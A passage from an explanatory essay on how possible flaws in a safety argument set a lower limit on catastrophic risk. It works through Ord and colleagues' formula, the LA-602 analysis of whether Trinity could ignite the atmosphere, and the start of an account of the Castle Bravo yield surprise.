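# Errors in the safety argument as a lower limit on catastrophic risk: Trinity, Castle Bravo and particle colliders

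## What does a calculated probability of catastrophe leave out?

Before experiments that carry a remote chance of a very large disaster, scientists have often tried to calculate that chance. Physicists did so before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, because some of them had wondered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight. Others did so for the particle colliders at Brookhaven in New York and at CERN near Geneva, after critics suggested that collisions there might create a black hole or a destructive form of matter. The answers were reassuring, and no disaster followed. But careful people with every reason to get a calculation right sometimes get it wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test called Castle Bravo, and it exploded with far more force than its designers had predicted. These cases raise the question of how far people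 can rely on a reassuring calculation that may itself be mistaken.

A calculated probability of catastrophe leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose experts examine a planned experiment and report a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010) calls it naive to take that figure as the probability of catastrophe, because the experts calculated it on the assumption that their reasoning is sound. If the reasoning contains a serious error, the figure is unsupported, and the chance of such an error in a long technical argument may be much larger than one in a billion. Among a billion arguments that all looked watertight, one would expect a good many to have hidden flaws.

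### The formula

Write X for the event that the catastrophe happens, and A for the event that the safety argument is sound. "Safety argument" here means the whole chain of theory, model and calculation that the experts offer to show that the catastrophe will not happen or is very unlikely. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬A is the event that the argument contains an error serious enough to void its conclusion. The vertical bar means "given that". Since the argument is either sound or unsound, the laws of probability give:

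P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The reader wants to know P(X), the chance of catastrophe with everything taken into account. The experts supply only P(X|A), the reported probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(A) is the chance that the argument is sound, and P(¬A) = 1 − P(A) is the flaw probability. P(X|¬A), the risk if flawed, is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. It may be small, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

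The product P(X|A) P(A) cannot be negative. Dropping it therefore leaves a lower limit:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The right-hand side is the flaw term, the part of the total risk that cannot be calculated from the safety argument itself. However much the experts refine their reported probability, a reader is not justified in believing that the total risk is lower than this term.

Ord and his co-authors work through the example of a report that calculates a one-in-a-billion risk. Suppose its argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives a risk of one in a million from a flawed argument. The case where the argument is sound adds slightly less than one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

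On these figures, if the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 999 to 1 that the argument had been flawed, and not that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred despite a sound argument. If a better calculation of the same kind cut the experts' figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the reader's total probability of catastrophe would fall by only about a tenth of one per cent.

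Experts can allow for their own fallibility inside the report, but only up to a point. They may offer two separate lines of reasoning for the same step, or include a margin for error in a sub-argument they trust less. Ord and colleagues encourage this, but point out that no argument can take full account of the possibility that it is itself flawed. That would need a further argument about the first one, and that argument could be flawed too.

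Readers who cannot redo the physics especially need the formula. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson considers a judge who must rely on expert witnesses to decide whether to halt a collider, and sets out the same formula for the court's use. Even if no court can check the particular argument, the judge can ask how often arguments of this kind turn out to be wrong.

### When the correction matters

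For most risks, the possibility of a flawed argument adds too little to the total probability to notice. The table keeps the probability of a flaw and the probability of catastrophe given a flaw at one in a thousand each, and varies only the reported probability.

| Reported probability | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | slightly under 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
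| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| zero | 1 in a million |

The correction for a flawed argument matters most when the reported probability is lower than the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. An engineer who expects one pump in ten to fail can ignore this correction. But when an expert reports a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the planet, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from possible errors in the argument, a risk the expert has not estimated.

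The stakes also have to be very large for the correction to matter, because it is tiny in absolute terms. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire can be ignored, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths adds a thousand expected deaths.

The last row of the table covers reports that call a catastrophe impossible, which means setting P(X|A) to zero. The first product is then zero and the total equals the flaw term, so "impossible" means impossible if the argument is sound. For example, the asteroid Apophis will pass close to the Earth in April 2029, and earlier calculations had left open a small chance of a collision in some later year. According to *APOPHIS* (2021), a study of how the 2029 pass will affect the asteroid's surface, observations made in 2021 ruled out an impact for the next hundred years. That conclusion assumes that nothing knocks Apophis off its path in the meantime.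 *Encounter circumstances of asteroid 99942 Apophis with the catalogue of known asteroids* (2024) searches for bodies that might do so. The chance of such an encounter altering the risk to the Earth is minimal, but the stated reason for the search is that the stakes are high.

An objector may reply that all this shows only that the risk is more uncertain than the experts supposed. Why should extra uncertainty push the estimate up? The flaw might be one that made the experiment look more dangerous than it is. The formula settles the matter when one subtracts the reported probability from both sides:

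P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The estimate rises when the risk if flawed exceeds the reported probability, and it falls when the risk if flawed is lower. So the objection is right in general, and doubt about the argument may well lower the estimate when a report gives a high chance of disaster. But doubt would lower a figure of one in a billion only if the catastrophe were less likely than that even when the experts' reasoning is wrong, and hardly anybody could claim to know that. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 possible flaws leave the catastrophe impossible, and that the remaining one gives it a 50% chance. The risk if flawed is then one in two thousand, which is still 500,000 times the reported figure.

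Ord and his co-authors answer the objection in the same way, though the passage in the preprint has P(X|A) where it should have P(X|¬A). This is a minor transcription error, of a kind they discuss elsewhere in the paper.

Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own case. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that they are wrong, and that safety reports should be taken at face value, would estimate the risk as nine-tenths of one in a billion plus one-tenth of one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the report's figure. The calculation depends on the two values of one in a thousand, which Ord and colleagues chose for illustration and which are hard to estimate.

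### Theory, model and calculation

A safety argument can fail in different places, and the 2010 paper sorts the failures into three kinds. A theory is the general background science, such as Newtonian mechanics, together with the accepted practice of a field. A model applies the theory to the case at hand, and so has to settle which objects to include and what to assume about them. The calculation works out the consequences. Writing T, M and C for the events that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, the chance that the argument is sound becomes:

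P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

A model's chance of being adequate depends on the theory behind it, because a bad theory is less likely to produce an adequate model. Ord and colleagues treat the calculation as independent of both, since people can do correct sums on wrong assumptions. They require theories and models only to be adequate, meaning that they predict the relevant features as precisely as the question needs. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, although physicists know it is inexact. If the theory, model and calculation each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the probability of a flaw in the argument would be about three in a thousand.

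Ord and his co-authors use Lord Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth as an example of a failure of theory. Kelvin, a Victorian physicist, assumed that the planet began molten and cooled from the outside. As such a body cools, the temperature just below its surface rises less steeply with depth, so he could use the present gradient to calculate how long the Earth had been cooling. He obtained a range of 24 million to 400 million years, and later settled on about 20 million. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Ord and his co-authors say Kelvin went wrong because nobody yet knew of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

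That account is wrong. Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter show in American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's calculation barely changes his answer. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so, which hold about 5 per cent of the mantle and therefore little of the radioactive heat. Kelvin's mistake was to treat the whole Earth as rigid. His former assistant John Perry pointed out in 1895 that if the interior can flow, it carries heat upwards and keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep for far longer. With a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-stirred interior, the measurements fit any age up to two or three billion years. This was a model error, because Kelvin applied sound physics of heat to a wrong description of the Earth.

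Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Sun is a clear case of theory error. He assumed that the Sun could draw only on the energy released when its matter fell together, and concluded that it could have shone for no more than 100 million years. A more careful description of the Sun would not have corrected this estimate, because the physics of his day did not include nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun. The result roughly agreed with his estimate of the Earth's age, which was also wrong, and England, Molnar and Richter think that the agreement strengthened his confidence in both.

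Predictions of asteroid orbits can contain a milder kind of model error. An astronomer predicting how close an asteroid will come to Earth must choose which other bodies to include in the model, since each pulls on the asteroid slightly. In *How selection and weighting of astrometric observations influence the impact probability* (2009), a study of Apophis, adding the four most massive asteroids to the model widened the spread of predicted miss distances in 2029 by about 17 per cent. *Close encounters of Near Earth Objects with large asteroids* (2014), a wider survey, concludes that a model with only the three largest bodies of the main asteroid belt may give inaccurate orbits. These models use the same gravitational theory but include different objects.

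The Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft lost in September 1999, is the standard example of a calculation error. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to a data file on the small thruster firings that kept the craft's flywheels from spinning too fast. The file was in pound-seconds, but the navigators read the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit the project's documents required. They therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. The errors added up over nine months, and the craft, which was meant to pass 226 kilometres above Mars, probably came within 57 kilometres. Engineers thought it could not survive below 80 kilometres. Members of the team had noticed discrepancies months earlier but had reported them only informally.

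Risk analysts usually divide uncertainty into parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values in a model, and model uncertainty, which is doubt about which model to use. Ord and his co-authors find this too crude because it leaves out mistakes in the calculation and failures of the background theory. Both categories cover doubts that analysts know they have. Kelvin gave a wide range for the Earth's age to allow for his uncertainty about rock temperatures and conductivity, but the Earth turned out to be more than ten times older than the top of that range. Even with today's best values for those quantities, his method would give only 24 to 96 million years. Choosing pessimistic values for every parameter, as cautious safety analysts often do, does not protect against an error like Kelvin's.

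Regulators have partly closed this gap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance on risk assessment adds completeness uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the analysis has left something out. The guidance distinguishes all of these uncertainties from randomness in the events themselves, a distinction that an earlier edition makes explicit. Completeness uncertainty comes close to describing what went wrong with the asteroid models, but none of the NRC's categories obviously covers a mistake in units.

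The three-way split is most useful for deciding how to check an argument. Repeating the calculations will catch a unit error but miss an asteroid that the argument left out. Perry wrote in *Nature* that he had long thought it hopeless to look for a mistake in Kelvin's arithmetic, so he examined the assumptions.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who cite this reasoning often treat three claims as one, though each needs different support. The weakest is that a reported probability is not the same as the risk. A stronger one is that, at any given time, there is a lower limit on the risk one can justifiably believe in. The strongest is that no amount of preparation can push this limit below some definite level.

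The formula alone shows that a reported probability is not the risk. Showing that the risk has a floor at a given time takes two further premises, that the argument might be flawed and that a flaw would leave some chance of disaster. Both are hard to deny for any real safety argument. The probability of a flaw and the probability of disaster given a flaw are much harder to estimate, but the floor exists whatever their size.

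Ord and colleagues support both claims and do not assert a fixed floor. They agree that some doubt will always remain, but they reject the complaint that this makes the situation hopeless, because a new argument, independent of the old one, will shrink the doubt. They add that the remaining doubt can be acceptable if it is small enough compared with the stakes.

A probability that never reaches zero can still fall below any fixed level. Suppose the flaw term starts at one in a million and each year of further checking halves it. It would be about one in a billion after ten years and about one in a trillion after twenty. A fixed floor therefore requires another premise, for instance that some errors would be common to every possible argument and that their probability does not decline however long people look. That premise may be true in particular cases, but it does not follow from the formula.

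### What study can change

The probabilities in the formula measure what people are justified in believing on the evidence, not what is physically possible. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, illustrates this with the first atomic test. He counts it as the first man-made existential risk, meaning a risk of annihilating intelligent life that began on Earth or of permanently and drastically curtailing its potential, although he holds that igniting the atmosphere is now known to have been physically impossible. He argues that a risk existed at the time because people had to give the outcome some probability based on the knowledge then available, and people can only base decisions on the knowledge they have.

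Assurance here means how confident the evidence entitles one to be that the catastrophe will not happen. Study improves assurance but cannot change whether air can burn. With another year of calculation in 1945, the physicists would have known better how the nitrogen in the atmosphere would behave, but the nitrogen itself would have been the same. Likewise, the 2021 observations of Apophis did not change its orbit.

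The air either can or cannot sustain the reaction under those conditions, so a lower limit of one in a million on the risk from such a test reflects uncertainty about which is true, not the fraction of tests that would ignite the atmosphere. If the uncertainty is about a single fact of nature, a thousand identical tests do not carry a thousand times the risk of one, because they all depend on the same fact and the first test would mostly settle it.

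When people build a device, preparation can change the device as well as what they know about it. Bostrom's example is the accidental release of self-replicating microscopic machines. Engineers could make the machines depend on a rare chemical that does not exist in the wild, confine them to sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. These measures lower the physical chance of disaster. They also lower the risk that remains if the safety argument is flawed, because a machine that runs out of its chemical will stop even if its designers have misjudged how fast it copies itself. But each safeguard needs a small safety argument of its own, and the claim that the chemical does not exist in the wild could be wrong. Bostrom also cautions that such accidents may be avoidable in principle, but military uses of the technology could bring risks that careful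 engineers would never have accepted.

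## How was ignition of the atmosphere ruled out?

Physicists calculated that air hot enough for nuclear reactions would always lose energy as radiation faster than it gained energy from the reactions, so the burning could not spread. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out this argument in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so the physicists at the test must have relied on earlier work. The evidence for that work is in letters, recollections and later histories.

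### From Berkeley to Trinity

The worry grew out of early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy, but it needs enormous heat because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Teller that a fission explosion might supply enough heat to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a group that included Teller, Konopinski and Hans Bethe developed the idea at Berkeley in July 1942. J. Robert Oppenheimer, later the director of Los Alamos, summarised the meeting in a memorandum of 20 August.

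If a bomb could make deuterium fuse, it might do the same to the nitrogen in the air. The nuclear physicists Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Teller raised this fear at the Berkeley meeting. The participants also considered nitrogen fusing with the hydrogen in water vapour. Bethe, later head of the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very improbable.

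Oppenheimer nevertheless travelled to Arthur Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan to consult him. Compton ran the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* retells Compton's later account, in which Oppenheimer asked whether the bomb might set off the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Compton recalled in his memoir *Atomic Quest* that they agreed further experiments were needed.

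Before the Trinity test, nobody had done the most relevant experiment, which was to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that Bethe's estimates put the explosion's temperature and pressure too low for ignition, but they judge that without data on nitrogen fusion the physicists could not call ignition impossible.

Teller also gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski and a colleague had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and had written one or two very good papers on it. Bethe did not date the papers, so he may have meant LA-602. References survive to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which would be the most direct evidence of what they had worked out before the test.

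Teller made a statement much closer to the event, in a letter to Fermi on 31 October 1945 about the hydrogen bomb he hoped to build. He assured Fermi that there was not the remotest possibility that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because the physicists had then extrapolated further from known facts. Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make the earlier test look riskier, but his remark agrees with what Wiescher and Langanke say about the missing data.

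Before July 1945 the physicists had calculations that pointed strongly against ignition, and these probably compared gains with losses much as the 1946 report does. No available document shows that they had the report's full argument, and they had no measurement of the main reaction.

Some popular accounts get the order wrong. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) dates Teller and Konopinski's announcement of the LA-602 findings to six months before Trinity. This error makes the decision to go ahead look better documented than it was. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the correct year.

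By the day of the test, the idea that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere had become a joke. Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the wartime managers of American science, watched the test and later wrote that the flash was so large and lasted so long that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

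The question came up again in early 1946, when the United States was preparing its first underwater atomic test. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe in March that he feared a bomb might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that nobody can imagine everything that might happen in new territory, and he found the case for running even the slightest risk of such a disaster very weak. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. LA-602 followed five months later. Bridgman may have prompted it, though no known document connects the two.

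### What could burn

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller began with the condition for a reaction to spread through air, which is that each newly heated region must produce more energy than it loses. If it does, the reaction passes from region to region through the whole atmosphere.

The physicists lacked several of the numbers they needed, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. If the air did not burn even under assumptions that favoured burning, it would not burn under realistic ones.

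Nitrogen was the constituent most to be feared. Oxygen, carbon and the rare gases in air have more stable nuclei and would yield comparatively little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways. They can merge into one silicon nucleus, which releases the most energy, but such mergers are rare and the energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not help to heat the surrounding air. The authors therefore settled on the reaction that produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is the nucleus of helium:

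N-14 + N-14 → Mg-24 + alpha particle + 17.7 MeV

An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit suited to single nuclei. Chemical burning releases roughly one electronvolt per atom. Other pairs of nuclei, such as oxygen and carbon, would release less than 17.7 MeV, but the calculation used that figure for every reaction.

It was harder to estimate how often the reaction would happen. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. A larger cross section means more frequent reactions. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen on nitrogen, so the paper set it at the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This assumes that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch.

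Electric repulsion would keep most nuclei in hot air from touching. Two nitrogen nuclei need a relative energy of between 8 and 9 MeV to overcome it. Slower ones can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, but the chance falls steeply as the energy drops. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the energy gain in two ways. The first uses the full cross-section of 2 barns at all energies, as if there were no repulsion. The second uses 2 barns above the barrier and, below it, multiplies that figure by the probability of tunnelling, using George Gamow's formula. The results differ greatly at low temperatures and converge at high ones, where most collisions have enough energy to overcome the repulsion.

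Hydrogen needed a separate check because, although ordinary air contains little of it, a bomb over the ocean could raise clouds of steam. The paper argued that a proton, the nucleus of hydrogen, presents a smaller target to nitrogen than another nitrogen nucleus does, about 1 barn at most, and that the relevant reactions would add little to the energy already assumed. It treated the protons, neutrons and alpha particles released by nitrogen fusion in the same way. Measured reactions of neutrons and alpha particles with nitrogen peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

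### Where the energy goes

A fusion reaction gives its energy to fast-moving nuclei, which transfer it most efficiently to other nuclei of similar mass, much as a billiard ball loses far more energy hitting another billiard ball than hitting a table-tennis ball. Electrons are thousands of times lighter, so they heat up more slowly and stay cooler than the nuclei.

The main energy loss comes from the electrons, which emit X-rays when they swerve near nuclei. This radiation is called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation", and hotter electrons emit more of it. For each temperature of the nuclei, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they take it from the nuclei. This balance gives the rate of loss. Assuming that the electrons were as hot as the nuclei would have made the loss look larger and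 the danger smaller.

They also had to show that the radiation would not keep the air hot. Cold air is very transparent to it, so most of it would escape. A large enough region might trap it, but the reaction would still fail, because at these temperatures heating the trapped radiation would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the burning nitrogen could provide. This second argument has some practical importance because the real Trinity fireball, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, was opaque at its height and did hold in its heat.

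The comparison can now be written as a single ratio, which the authors called the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

Burning can sustain itself only if this ratio falls below one. At lower temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains, but fusion speeds up faster than radiation as the temperature rises, so the ratio drops. Its minimum is about 1.6, at a temperature of around 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees, stated as an energy). Above that temperature, nearly all collisions are energetic enough to react, so the gains level off while the radiation keeps growing.

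A margin of 1.6 is not large, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls the fall in the ratio disquieting. At the worst temperature, the air would lose 60 per cent more energy than it gained, assuming that every nitrogen nucleus reacted at its full geometric size and every reaction yielded 17.7 MeV.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

A bomb would also have to heat enough air. If the hot region is too small, the alpha particles escape and deposit their energy in cold air, where it doesn't help sustain the reaction. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* estimates that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres on average before giving up its energy, and so takes a sphere of air with that radius as the smallest that could sustain the reaction.

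Heating just the nuclei in such a sphere to 10 MeV would take the energy of more than 20,000 megatons of TNT, calculated from the density of air. That is about a million times the energy of the 20-kiloton Trinity bomb and more than 400 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba of 1961. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, so Trinity fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

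The shortfall is much smaller if nitrogen fuses into oxygen and carbon instead. These heavier products would stop sooner, so heating a sphere of only 7 metres' radius might be enough. That would take about one five-hundredth of the energy, or some 40 megatons if a bomb could put all its energy into that air. No bomb could, but "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also suggested that a hydrogen bomb burning deuterium might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, since it would waste less energy as radiation. The size argument is therefore weaker for very large hydrogen bombs than it looks for Trinity. The energy balance offers more protection if nitrogen fuses into oxygen and carbon, because that reaction releases less energy than the one the paper had assumed, which raises the ratio of losses to gains.

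*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* then added an energy loss that grows with the size of the fire. In a large region of hot air, X-rays are likely to hit electrons on their way out. When the electrons are very hot, the X-rays on average gain energy from these collisions and carry it away, which is called the inverse Compton effect. By the paper's estimate, this effect could more than triple the safety factor, depending on the temperature. It would also put out a fire that did start, because it would become strong before the burning had spread more than a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

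In the report's summary, the authors rule out dangerous temperatures unless somebody builds far larger bombs. In the next sentence, which Inside Science reproduces, they held that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of the required size, more than 1,000 cubic metres in volume. Wiescher and Langanke quote the first passage and conclude that a potential danger remained for such bombs, but this conclusion does not take the next sentence into account.

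### The authors' reservations

The body of the report ends less confidently than its summary. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to propagate, and that unlimited burning was even less likely. But they allowed a "distant probability" that some less simple mode of burning might maintain itself in the atmosphere. They had treated the fire as a flat front moving through uniform air, and a real fire might spread in a way that lost less energy. They also called further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

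They also raised the possibility that a fire that stopped within a few hundred metres could still be catastrophic worldwide, through ground shock and radioactive contamination. The worry is reasonable if such a fire could start at all. On the report's figures, complete fusion of the nitrogen within 300 metres would release roughly 1.5 million megatons. The inverse Compton effect would limit the fire to about that distance, so it would not by itself prevent a disaster. Ruling out this smaller fire requires the argument that energy losses already exceed gains inside the hot region.

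The project's secret history, the *Manhattan District History*, repeated the calculation and declared that science and common sense had assured that the atmosphere could not be ignited. Yet it left open a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth by converting its mass to energy, and admitted that almost nobody knew what powered exploding stars.

### Three in a million

The best-known figure for the risk comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. By her account, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance of vaporising the Earth, and they had put the chance slightly lower. Earlier in the article, she reports him saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind. That sounds like a refusal to accept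 any risk at all, which is hard to reconcile with the numerical limit.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubted that any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. LA-602 does not estimate the risk of catastrophe, and Kent found nothing in it from which anyone could derive an estimate. The report compares energy gains with energy losses, and a ratio of 1.6 between them is not a probability. Calculating one would have required estimates of how likely each assumption was to be wrong and by how much, which the report does not attempt.

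Kent's argument has a gap, because the report he examined was written after the test, and Compton could in principle have had in mind a wartime estimate that has since disappeared. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about this through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe replied that the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues was definitive, and that it allowed no meaningful statement about probabilities because no plausible explosion could meet the conditions for ignition. He suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". Bethe was recalling events more than half a century old, through an intermediary, but he had led the division that did the theoretical work, and nobody has produced a calculation that contradicts him.

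That does not settle whether Compton said it. Kent infers that he probably did, since he never corrected Buck, and AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* draws the same conclusion because Compton lived until 1962 and was still lecturing in the month before his death. His silence is weak evidence, because he may have thought a magazine article was not worth correcting publicly. If Compton did say it, the number is best read as his own limit on acceptable risk. AI Impacts multiplies it by the world population of the time, about 2.3 billion, to get roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

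Bethe had already rejected Buck's figure in public in 1976. Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, had cited it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 1975, when he warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air and the sea. Bethe answered that there had never been any such probability, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

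Bethe was almost certainly right that the atmosphere could not ignite, but the physicists could not have been as sure in July 1945 as he was in 1976, because they had no measurement of the main reaction and were more likely to have overlooked something. The three-in-a-million figure measures neither the physical chance of ignition nor how sure they were. There is no sign that they tried to estimate the chance that their argument was flawed.

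The fear lasted partly because it had got into a document sent to Washington, as a Manhattan Project scientist quoted by AI Impacts complained. From time to time an official would come across it and raise the question again.

### What later work found

Experimenters began to close the main gap in the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how nitrogen, oxygen and other nuclei fuse. For secrecy, the laboratory did not tell Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, what they were for. He and his colleagues found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than their geometric size suggests. Switkowski and colleagues measured the reaction again at low energies in 1976, and the fusion cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn.

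Using a cross-section of 1 barn in the 1946 calculation halves the energy gain, so the lowest safety factor doubles to above 3. The actual safety margin is far larger, because a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, where nitrogen nuclei almost never fuse. That is tens of thousands of times lower than the dangerous temperature.

The hydrogen bombs tested in the 1950s and early 1960s released up to about 2,500 times as much energy as Trinity, and none ignited the air. Each test directly showed only that its own conditions were safe, but together the tests covered most of the range of conditions that had worried the physicists.

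Dudley's letter also led the US Department of Energy to ask for a new assessment. Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, replied that extremely conservative calculations had shown that it was completely impossible for the air or the sea to sustain such reactions, even with bombs of unrealistically high yield. In 1979 two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a general analysis in *Physical Review A*.

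Weaver and Wood derived the conditions that a self-sustaining nuclear fire must meet to travel arbitrarily far through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They considered fires in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter and fires in which the matter is much hotter. In 1946 Konopinski and his colleagues had calculated the second kind in detail and dismissed the first with a brief argument about the energy needed to fill space with radiation. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither kind could spread through the Earth's atmosphere or oceans under any circumstances.

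They also calculated that the oceans could burn if the water held about twenty times as much deuterium as it does, one part in 300 instead of one part in 6,000. Even then, igniting them would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, about 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba.

### Which errors would have mattered

Much of LA-602 could have been wrong without endangering anybody. LA-602 overstated the cross section and assumed that every reaction yields the full 17.7 MeV, and both errors made ignition look more likely than it was. Misjudging the distance an alpha particle travels by a factor of ten or more would also have been harmless, because in its calculation the air loses more energy than it gains whatever the size of the fireball.

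Suppose instead that nitrogen nuclei fused twice as readily as they assumed. At around 10 MeV, the energy gained from fusion would then have exceeded the bremsstrahlung losses by about a quarter, and their claim that air cannot burn at any temperature would have depended on the inverse Compton effect alone. Trinity would still have been safe, because it could not have heated more than a tiny fraction of the necessary air to that temperature. An error in the energy needed to heat the air would also have been harmless, so long as the energy balance held. For the first test, a single mistake in either argument would not have changed the outcome, because the other would still have applied. For bombs a thousand times larger, the limit on how much air the bomb could heat gave less protection, so safety depended more on the energy balance.

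Both arguments assumed that a fire in the air would be a region of hot gas in which nuclei collide at random, and that fusion between nitrogen nuclei would supply most of the energy. As with Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, pessimistic numbers could not protect against an unforeseen reaction or way of burning. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo failed to account for such a reaction in the bomb's lithium.

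Their "less simple mode of burning" was therefore the most important reservation, and more careful work on the cross section would not have removed it. Weaver and Wood did much to answer it in 1979, because their conditions apply to any flat burning front, not only the one Konopinski and his colleagues had pictured. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had been testing hydrogen bombs for more than two decades.

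## Why was the Castle Bravo bomb stronger than predicted?

The Castle Bravo bomb released about two and a half times as much energy as its designers expected, and most accounts attribute this to one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel. The United States detonated the bomb on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded 15 megatons, more than any other American test, and its fallout reached inhabited islands over 100 miles away.

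American designers exploded a hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, in November 1952. It burned liquid deuterium, which has to be kept extremely cold, so the device weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes how a Soviet test in August 1953 turned the next American series, Operation Castle, into a hurried search for a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. Bravo, the first shot of that series, used lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium that needs no refrigeration. The device weighed about 23,500 pounds.

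### What lithium does in a hydrogen bomb

Deuterium fuses much more readily with tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, than with itself. Tritium is scarce and decays within years, so the designers used lithium to make it during the explosion. Natural lithium is about 7.5 per cent lithium-6, and the rest is lithium-7, which has one more neutron. The designers enriched Bravo's lithium to about 40 per cent lithium-6, leaving about 60 per cent lithium-7.

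A fission bomb sets off the process by compressing and heating the fuel and flooding it with neutrons. Lithium-6 then goes through two steps:

neutron + lithium-6 → tritium + helium-4 + 4.8 MeV

tritium + deuterium → helium-4 + neutron + 17.6 MeV

The second step releases one neutron, which replaces the one used in the first step. The cycle can therefore repeat until the fuel flies apart, but it does not increase the supply of neutrons.

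Lithium-7 can also produce tritium, but only if the neutron that hits it is fast enough to break the nucleus apart:

neutron + lithium-7 → tritium + helium-4 + neutron − 2.5 MeV

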